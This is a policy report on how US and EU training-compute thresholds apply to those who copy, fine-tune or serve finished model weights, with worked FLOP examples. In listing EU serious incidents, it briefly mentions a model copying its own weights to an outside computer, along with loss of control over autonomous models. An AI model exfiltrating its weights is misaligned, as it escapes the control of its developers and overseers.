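# What training-compute thresholds require once a model's weights exist

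## What the thresholds count and what can be done with finished weights

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff that identifies the most powerful AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first such threshold in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. The order imposed reporting requirements for models above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

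Both numbers describe how a developer makes a model. But a finished model is a computer file, so someone who has never trained a model can download it, alter it, or run it for a million customers. Whether a threshold affects that person depends on the wording of each law and on how much computation they use, which varies enormously between these activities.

### Weights, training and inference

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a very large collection of numbers arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets these numbers, which are called parameters or weights. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, measure how badly it predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

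Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the long run of next-token prediction on a huge body of text, and it gives the model most of its general knowledge. Post-training is shorter and teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again later.

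Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a prompt through the weights and produces an answer one token at a time, without changing the weights.

Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, whereas a chip's performance is the number of operations it can do per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its maximum speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore about 53,000 of these chip-weeks.

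### Two formulas and two example models

To process one token, the computer takes each weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Inference stops there. Training needs a second, backward pass through the model to work out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because the computer has to calculate corrections with respect to both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains. Two plus four makes six:

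- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Both estimates go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They are approximations that leave out a term that grows with the length of the text the model is reading, which matters little for short passages but more for very long ones. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their weights on any given token, so researchers put only the active parameters into the formula, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does.

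The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the AI Act, give two ways to estimate a model's compute. One is the training formula. The other multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so the choice can matter near a threshold.

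Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example. It is an older model, from July 2024, but Meta published the figures and released the weights for anyone to download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of pre-training text. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. It is nearly four times the EU threshold and well short of 10^26, and an error of 30% in either direction would not move it across either threshold. We call this the 405B example.

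For the laws that set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, this report uses a larger hypothetical model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP (the "2×10^26 example"). Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens would take this much compute. Many other combinations would too, and only the total determines whether a model crosses the threshold.

### What each use of the weights costs

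Here is what happens when someone gets hold of the 405B example and puts it to use.

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Copying the file | 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB | almost none | about 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.006% |
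| One exchange of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 405 billion × 1,000 | 8.1 × 10^14 | 0.000000002% |
| Serving 12.3 trillion tokens | 2 × 405 billion × 12.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 26% |
| Serving 46.8 trillion tokens | 2 × 405 billion × 46.8 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 100% |

Copying is the extreme case because it takes disk space and bandwidth but practically no arithmetic. At 16 bits per weight, the file is about 810 gigabytes. Whoever receives it has an exact copy of what 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training produced, without having performed any of that computation. They still need hardware to run it, and the weights alone exceed the combined memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips.

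Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about 13 chip-weeks on the A100 at full speed, or twice that if the chips run at half their peak. A small company or a university lab could do this, and it is a modest amount of fine-tuning by a large developer's standards. Erben and colleagues estimate, in what they call an educated guess, that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of this model, the stage in which it learns from example answers, took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 140 times the compute of the billion-token job, but only about 1% of pre-training. These percentages measure only compute, and a model's abilities can change far out of proportion to the compute used.

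The compute used for serving a model, meaning running it for oneself or for others, starts at almost nothing and accumulates. A service with a million daily users who each go through 1,000 tokens a day would take more than thirty years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while one with a hundred million such users would take about four months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the cumulative compute of a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. For any model that uses all its weights on every token, serving compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, because training takes about six FLOP per weight per token and serving takes about two.

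Whether these operations count toward the legal threshold depends on their purpose as well as their size. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, which the European Commission takes to include, as a general rule, everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the compute used to generate it counts, including compute for samples the developer discarded. Running safety tests on the same model doesn't count. Answering customers doesn't change the weights, so by the same logic it shouldn't count either, even if it involves trillions of tokens.

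Much of the compute behind a model can fall outside the count when the model is trained by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student's developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating a billion tokens of text with the 405B example would therefore add about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to the student's total, which would exclude the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

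Heim and Koessler recommend counting less compute than the Commission does. They would have the law count only the final pre-training run, as published estimates of training compute typically do, partly because many different people fine-tune the same model many times. They think measuring compute again for every version, and perhaps reporting and testing again too, would be extremely burdensome.

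### Why legislators chose training compute

The main attraction of a training-compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before the model exists, which lets a regulator act before the model reaches the public. Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the Commission quotes in its guidelines, states that developers can know whether they will cross the threshold before training ends, because training takes so much planning and they allocate so much hardware in advance. Erben and colleagues think that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. At that stage, nobody can test the model's capabilities or count its users.

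Outsiders can also check how much training compute was used, at least in principle. The company that rents out the chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design. Erben and colleagues caution that getting this information from cloud companies may require new legal powers or voluntary cooperation.

Training compute is also linked to capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, across eight orders of magnitude. On their fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more data. Models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler, who favour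 compute thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, and whether it is good enough even for that is disputed.

Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold lets legislators spare small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, on optimistic 2024 prices. These costs are a good guide to who can make such a model but a much less reliable guide to who can change one, since the billion-token fine-tune of the 405B example would cost around $1,700 at the same prices.

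### Three questions to put to every rule

A rule that mentions a compute threshold can still do very different things to the person who downloads a model. To find out what it does, one has to ask:

1. What event triggers the duty? It could be a training run that passes the threshold, or the release of the model, or the shipment of its weights abroad.
2. Who bears the duty? Candidates include the original developer, a company that fine-tunes the model, and a company that merely runs it.
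3. How long does the duty last? A report may discharge it in an afternoon, or it may continue for as long as the model is in use.

The first and third questions are easy to confuse. A training run crosses a threshold once, but the law can still apply to the model afterward, just as a car owner must keep the car insured for as long as it is on the road. Training compute suits rules of this kind because it is a fact about the past. Once a developer has used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a set of weights, nothing that happens later can bring the total below 10^25.

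The EU rules contain both sorts of duty, and crossing the threshold once triggers both. The provider (roughly, whoever develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold. Apart from updates, this is a one-time task. The provider must also continuously assess and reduce the model's systemic risks throughout its lifecycle. The Commission defines the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing through the model's availability and use, so this second duty can last for years after training ends.

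When a model is copied, it can be unclear who has a continuing duty. Suppose a hosting company downloads the 405B example and serves it unchanged. The company did none of the training, but the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A rule for anyone who trains a model past 10^25 FLOP would place no duties on the company, while a rule for anyone who supplies such a model would give it the same duties as Meta. The company can tell which applies only from the wording of the definition, because the compute figure is the same under both rules.

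## 2023 to 2025: The US reporting order and the export licence for model weights

The United States has tried attaching duties to both the training of a model and the movement of its weights. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on companies that develop very large models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad. Both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the federal government enforces neither today. A hosting company with a copy of the 2×10^26 example model would have had almost no duties under the order, but it might have needed permission under the Diffusion Rule to transfer the weights.

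### The reports that Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order instructs government departments, so this one could not bind AI companies by itself. Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

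The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Helping non-experts to make biological weapons was one of its examples. A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards that block such uses. Each company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

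- its current and planned training, and how it protects the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and possesses the model's weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and what the company did about them.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university departments could afford. Commerce acknowledged in September 2024 that the general threshold of 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

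### Whether holding a copy was enough

The item about possession of weights required a developing company to report on who possessed them, but possessing weights did not make someone a reporting company. The next paragraph of section 4.2 makes this fairly clear, because it required reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. The drafters could have written a similar duty for those who merely possessed a model, but they did not.

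So a company that only acquired a copy of the 2×10^26 example owed no report on it. The government might still have learned of the copy from the original developer, which had to report who possessed the weights. The developer could do that if it gave copies to a few business partners, but not if it posted the weights on a public website, because it then wouldn't know who held them.

The order arguably contained one exception, because it asked model developers about the weights of "any dual-use foundation models", which isn't limited to models they trained themselves. A company already building its own 10^26 model might therefore have had to disclose a competitor's weights stored on its servers, while a company with no such project would not.

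A large hosting company could also have had to report because of its hardware. The threshold was a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre with very fast connections between machines. That is about 320,000 of the A100 chips from the previous section. The owner had to report such a cluster whether it was used for training or for answering customers. However, serving a model rarely requires so large a cluster in one place. If a hundred million people each used 1,000 tokens a day on a one-trillion-parameter version of the 2×10^26 example, the service would average about 2.3 × 10^18 operations per second, or around 2% of the cluster's theoretical peak.

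### Why the position of fine-tuning was unclear

The order's threshold applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The order did not define "training" or "developing", and it gave no method for adding up computation when one company trains a model and another trains it further. Unlike California's 2024 bill, which used the same number, the order had no explicit provisions for derivative models.

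Suppose a company had fine-tuned the one-trillion-parameter version of the 2×10^26 example on a billion tokens. This would have taken 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% of the original training compute. If the order counted all the computation used to produce the weights, the company was arguably developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it counted only the company's own computation, the company would have needed to train on about 17 trillion tokens, half as many as the original developer used, before it had to report.

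The wording slightly favours the first reading, because the number describes the model rather than whoever trained it. But the content of the reports favours the second, because a company that briefly fine-tunes someone else's model could report little about how the original training run was protected against spies.

Counting all of a model's training compute can be the less strict reading. Fine-tuning the 405B model in the example on 41 billion tokens of genetic sequences takes about 10^23 FLOP, which is the threshold for models trained primarily on biological data. If only the new run counts, a slightly longer one would require a report, provided the model met the rest of the definition. Under the cumulative reading, the training data is 15.6 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text with a little biology at the end. No report is due, because the model was not trained "primarily" on biological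 data and its total compute is below 10^26 FLOP.

Commerce at first avoided the question by surveying only companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, these models. The survey went out on 26 January 2024 and was mandatory. A company that had only fine-tuned a model did not have to file unless Commerce contacted it.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) addressed a different worry, that foreigners might rent American computers to train models for hacking. It required Commerce to propose regulations making American cloud providers report such customers' identities and the existence of their training runs. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same information to the American provider, which would pass it to Commerce.

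Until Commerce chose other criteria, a model counted if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and its developer trained it on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that theoretical peak, the cluster would take about 23 days to train the 2×10^26-operation example.

The clause covered only transactions "to train a large AI model", not inference. A foreign company could have rented American chips to serve the 2×10^26 example to those hundred million users and passed 10^26 operations after about 500 days, and its cloud provider would not have had to report anything under this clause. The order also called for identity checks on foreign resellers' foreign customers, whatever they used the machines for, so a company renting through such a reseller would have had to prove its identity. The government would have learned from these checks who had an account, but not that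 the customer was running a powerful model.

Fine-tuning is again harder to classify, because the 2×10^26 example "requires" more than 10^26 operations in total, even if the foreign customer performs only a small fraction of them. The cluster condition would probably have excluded most such jobs, since a billion-token fine-tune doesn't need a cluster of 320,000 chips, which would finish it in one minute at full speed.

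### The proposed quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reporting. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), "conducting any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, or planning to conduct one within six months, would trigger the duty to report. The duty would apply to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone located in the United States, not only to companies.

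The draft also defined training broadly enough to cover fine-tuning. The definition included any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it named reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, as an example. But the threshold now applied to a run, so a small fine-tune of an enormous model would not have triggered a report. The draft had no rule for adding stages together, which left it unclear whether pre-training with 0.9 × 10^26 operations followed by post-training with 0.2 × 10^26 was one run above the threshold or two runs below it.

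The timetable shows how long the duty would have lasted. Imagine that the rule had been in force and a developer had finished training the 2×10^26 example in March 2025:

1. By 15 April 2025 the developer notifies the bureau of the run and of any others planned up to 15 October.
2. The bureau sends questions, which the developer must answer within 30 days. They have to cover training, security, red-team results, and who owns and possesses the weights.
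3. If the developer starts no other large run and acquires no large cluster, it confirms this each quarter for seven quarters.
4. After the seventh confirmation, due on 15 January 2027, it can stop.

The quarterly reports would have ended even if the model had a billion users by then, and someone who received a copy of the weights would never have had to file any. As in the order, only the hardware rules applied to people who had not developed anything. They had to report "coming into possession" of a large enough cluster, but not of weights.

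The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That suggests it wasn't thinking of people who fine-tune models, but the estimate is weak evidence because hardly any models above the threshold existed to fine-tune. The proposal never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and the order behind it was revoked two months later.

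### A licence to send weights abroad

Exporters need permission before they export a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also added model weights to the government's list of controlled goods and technology, under entry number (ECCN) 4E091. The control covered the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

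The bureau's central concern here was that thieves who obtained a set of weights could copy it and send it anywhere instantly, which is impossible with physical chips. At 16 bits per weight, a one-trillion-parameter version of the 2×10^26 example is a file of about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The rule required a licence for three kinds of movement: export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. If an American developer sent the weights of the 2×10^26 example to a German company, and that company wanted to send a copy to a partner in Brazil, the German company would need a separate licence, even though it did none of the training. A transfer between two American companies inside the United States was not an export.

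The chances of getting a licence depended on the destination. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, reports a presumption of approval for 18 allied countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and a presumption of denial for everywhere else. Exporters could also use a licence exception for recipients in the allied group whose headquarters and ultimate parent company were also in the group. The German company would probably have received its copy without trouble, but the Brazilian partner probably would not have received one.

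The bureau wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on access through applications or APIs, which let one program send requests to another. A developer could therefore keep the model from the 2×10^26 example on servers in Virginia and answer questions from Brazil without a licence. If it moved the weights to a data centre in São Paulo for faster responses, it would need a licence, even though customers would get the same model and the same answers. The rule controlled where the weights were, on the theory that someone who can only send prompts can't copy the weights.

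AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a new "red flag", or warning sign, for cloud providers whose computers help certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model covered by ECCN 4E091. The risk was that the provider would be helping the customer to export the weights unlawfully. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised these providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. The warning concerned training, like the cloud clause in Order 14110, and did not mention customers who rent computers to run a finished model.

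### Published weights and what people make from them

The bureau required no licence for open-weight models, however much compute was used to train them. It called this consistent with its general practice and cited a July 2024 report from the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The NTIA had found too little evidence about the marginal risks of open models (the danger they add beyond what people could do without them) to justify restricting them. It recommended collecting better evidence and keeping the option of restricting some future models.

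The exemption makes sense for people who pass on weights that are already public, since requiring a licence to send Brazil a file that anyone there can download would achieve nothing. It is harder to defend for the developer who first publishes the weights. The developer in the 2×10^26 example would have needed permission to send them to one hospital in São Paulo, but could have posted them online for everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to keep them from. If the danger is that hostile governments will get the weights, publishing them is worse than sending them to the hospital. The exemption therefore depends on the NTIA's judgment about risk, which was explicitly provisional.

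Further training complicates this. Suppose a company downloads a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, fine-tunes it on private data and doesn't publish the result. The exemption for published weights doesn't obviously cover the new weights, even though the fine-tuning added only 0.003% to the training compute and anyone abroad can already get the original model. Whether the company would need a licence to export the new weights depends on how the detailed notes to ECCN 4E091 count the original model's training compute. Counting all of it would restrict the export of minor variations on a freely available model. If only the new training counted, the company wouldn't need a licence unless that training was on the scale of a frontier developer's.

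For weights that were closed from the start, it makes sense to count the computation inherited from the original model. Otherwise the German company could have fine-tuned its copy for an afternoon and sent the altered file to Brazil without a licence.

The table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to an example closed-weight model trained with 2×10^26 operations if all three were in force. The recipient of the copied weights is a hosting company that trains no large models of its own.

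| | Order 14110 | Proposed quarterly rule | Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Developing a model above 10^26, or intending to | A training run above 10^26, or a plan for one within six months | Sending the weights abroad, between foreign countries or within one |
| Who bears it | The developing company | Whoever conducts the run | Whoever sends the weights |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing, with no stated end | Until seven quarters pass without a new run or cluster | Every transfer, for as long as the weights stay closed |
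| The host receives a copy | No report | No report | The sender needs a licence or an exception if the copy crosses a border |
| The host fine-tunes it on a billion tokens | Unclear | No report | No licence to fine-tune; probably one to send the result abroad |
| The host serves it | No report, unless the host has a huge cluster | No report, unless the host acquires a huge cluster | No licence for API access; a licence or an exception to put the weights on a foreign server |

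### Revocation and the missing replacement

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The revocation withdrew the instructions to collect reports on large models and to regulate cloud providers.

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule, and it told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime. The bureau therefore never enforced the licence requirement for weights after compliance became mandatory.

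The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, however, because repeal requires a new rulemaking. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Commerce had not completed one. In its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO noted that the web version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced" while the PDF version called it "initiated". Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

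This leaves a small risk for anyone who relied on the announcement. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute. If the developer of the 2×10^26 example had sent its closed weights to Brazil without a licence in June 2025, a future administration could in theory have brought a case against it until June 2030. The developer would have a good argument that it had relied on the government's assurance. Pillsbury still advises exporters of covered weights to check their transactions against the rule.

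The bureau did try to complete the rescission. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. An earlier regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework, but did not make clear whether those portions included the control on weights. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, found in its 2026 mid-year update that the bureau still had not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

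The closest federal successor to the reporting order is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary government oversight of them. The Congressional Research Service describes it as stopping short of licensing or advance approval. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, officials are to identify these models through classified tests of their hacking abilities. Selection therefore depends on what a model can do and not directly on its training compute. An exact copy should score the same as the original on such a test. A fine-tuned copy might score higher, and officials could find this out by testing it, without having to decide whose computation to count.

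## 2024: The EU AI Act and unmodified copies of a model

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a very large model has duties for as long as the model is available and in use, but a company that only copies or runs the model does not take on those duties. A hosting company that downloads the 405B example and serves it unchanged therefore has no duties under the rules tied to training compute, even if it serves more people than Meta does. It may still have duties under the separate part of the Act that covers AI systems. There is an exception for models whose developers have kept them out of the EU.

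### How the Act picks out the most powerful models

The Act's model rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives examples of such risks, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

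Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but a developer can contest this with other evidence. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, without a new act of the European Parliament and Council.

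The provider should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining the method. For the 405B example, Meta would report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below the threshold, the European Commission says the provider has to keep counting compute for the rest of the model's life. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and a year later plans another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total will be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this.

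When it notifies the Commission, the provider can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to argue that its model doesn't have high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still presents risks that someone must keep managing. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

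This route could be useful for older models, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model from July 2024 will be much weaker relative to the models of 2027 than it was relative to those of 2024. The route is less clear for a provider whose model falls behind after notification. The Commission states in an FAQ only that it may consider information submitted later.

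The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, mentions several, such as the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Use after training can therefore create new duties. If a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP became hugely popular, the Commission could designate it partly for that reason. It could presumably do so even if most people used the model through other companies' servers, but the duties would still fall on the model's provider.

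These duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold that its provider failed to report. The duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may face a fine. *Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so someone who holds a copy should be able to look up the model's status.

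### Duties that outlast the training run

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
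- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, such as someone stealing the weights or the model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

The provider also has the duties that apply to general-purpose models without systemic risk. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence can exempt the provider from the first two duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

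This work continues after training. Under recital 114, providers should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 extends this to cybersecurity "if appropriate". Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines treat "development, market availability, and use" as stages of a single model's lifecycle, so any further development by the provider is part of that model, even if the provider sells the result under a new name. If Meta fine-tuned the 405B example again and released it as a new product, it would have to update its existing documentation and risk assessment, but it wouldn't have to notify a second model.

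A provider can meet a continuous duty without constant testing, because the Commission accepts a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Similarly, the provider writes the documentation once and then keeps it current.

It is less clear when the lifecycle ends, because the guidelines don't name an event that ends it, such as the provider withdrawing the model from sale. If "use" includes use by strangers, Meta's duties last as long as anyone runs a downloaded copy, which could be decades. Meta couldn't see the prompts sent to such a copy or switch it off. The Commission wants risk measures to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", which probably limits what Meta would have to do about these copies. For example, Meta could still test the weights against newly discovered attacks and publish a warning. The guidelines aren't binding,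 so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle how long the duties last.

The model's legal status can change even though its training compute can never fall. A successful rebuttal removes it from the class. The Commission could also raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and the 405B example would then lose the presumption of high-impact capabilities even though no one had altered it.

### Which operations count towards the threshold

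The general rule is that providers count the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines applies this rule to some difficult cases. When a developer merges existing models' weights into a new model, the compute used to train those weights counts. Compute doesn't count if it was used for helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, or for exploratory research that helps only because the staff learned something from it.

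The rule on synthetic (computer-generated) training data excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Two developers could therefore train identical models on the same synthetic text but report different compute totals if one bought the text privately and the other found it online.

The annex doesn't mention the compute used to answer customers. Recital 111 supports excluding that compute, because the recital refers to activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment".

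Counting this compute would also have the strange result that a model could cross the threshold without any change to its weights. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. If a hundred million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, serving them would make up the difference in about nine months. If the weights were public, the developer couldn't keep count, because much of the computing would happen on other companies' servers.

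Serving compute might count in one case. If a provider saves its model's private replies and later trains the model on them, the replies seem to be synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. The annex doesn't mention this case, but its rule on private synthetic data would include the compute used to generate the replies. That compute would usually be small. Generating 100 billion tokens with the 405B example takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of its original training compute.

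The phrase "prior to deployment" is harder to reconcile with the Commission's instruction to keep counting after release. Read strictly, the phrase would exclude any compute a provider used after the first release. The Commission evidently reads it differently, perhaps because each updated version has its own deployment. Under either reading, compute used for ordinary serving doesn't count.

### Who is the provider of an unmodified copy

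The Act's rules on models "only regulate the 'provider'", according to the European Commission's FAQ. A provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (the full definition is in *Article 3*, on the Commission's website). Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is supplied free of charge.

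A hosting company that serves a downloaded copy of the 405B example meets neither part of this definition, because it didn't develop the model and Meta had already made it available. The Act defines importers, distributors and deployers only for AI systems, so a company that passes on a model has no equivalent role. Putting its own brand on the copy shouldn't make the company a provider either, since it still wouldn't have developed the model.

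The European Commission similarly treats a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository as the provider. If a company commissions a model and places it on the market, that company is the provider, rather than the contractor that trains the model. This depends on whose authority the training takes place under, which the contracts may help to show.

Customers have even fewer obligations. In the FAQ's example, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not a provider and doesn't have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

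Internal use matters mainly to developers, who might hope to avoid the Act by never releasing a model. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own model and used it to decide who gets a loan would therefore be a provider, even if no customer used the model directly. According to the Commission's 2024 answers, the exception for purely internal use doesn't cover the largest models, those with systemic risk. But a bank that used an unmodified copy of Meta's 405B model for the same purpose would not be the model's provider, because Meta had already placed it on the market.

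### Duties that attach to AI systems

The bank might still have duties because of what it uses the model for. Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A company that downloads the 405B model and builds a customer-service chatbot with it is usually the provider of that system, while Meta remains the provider of the model.

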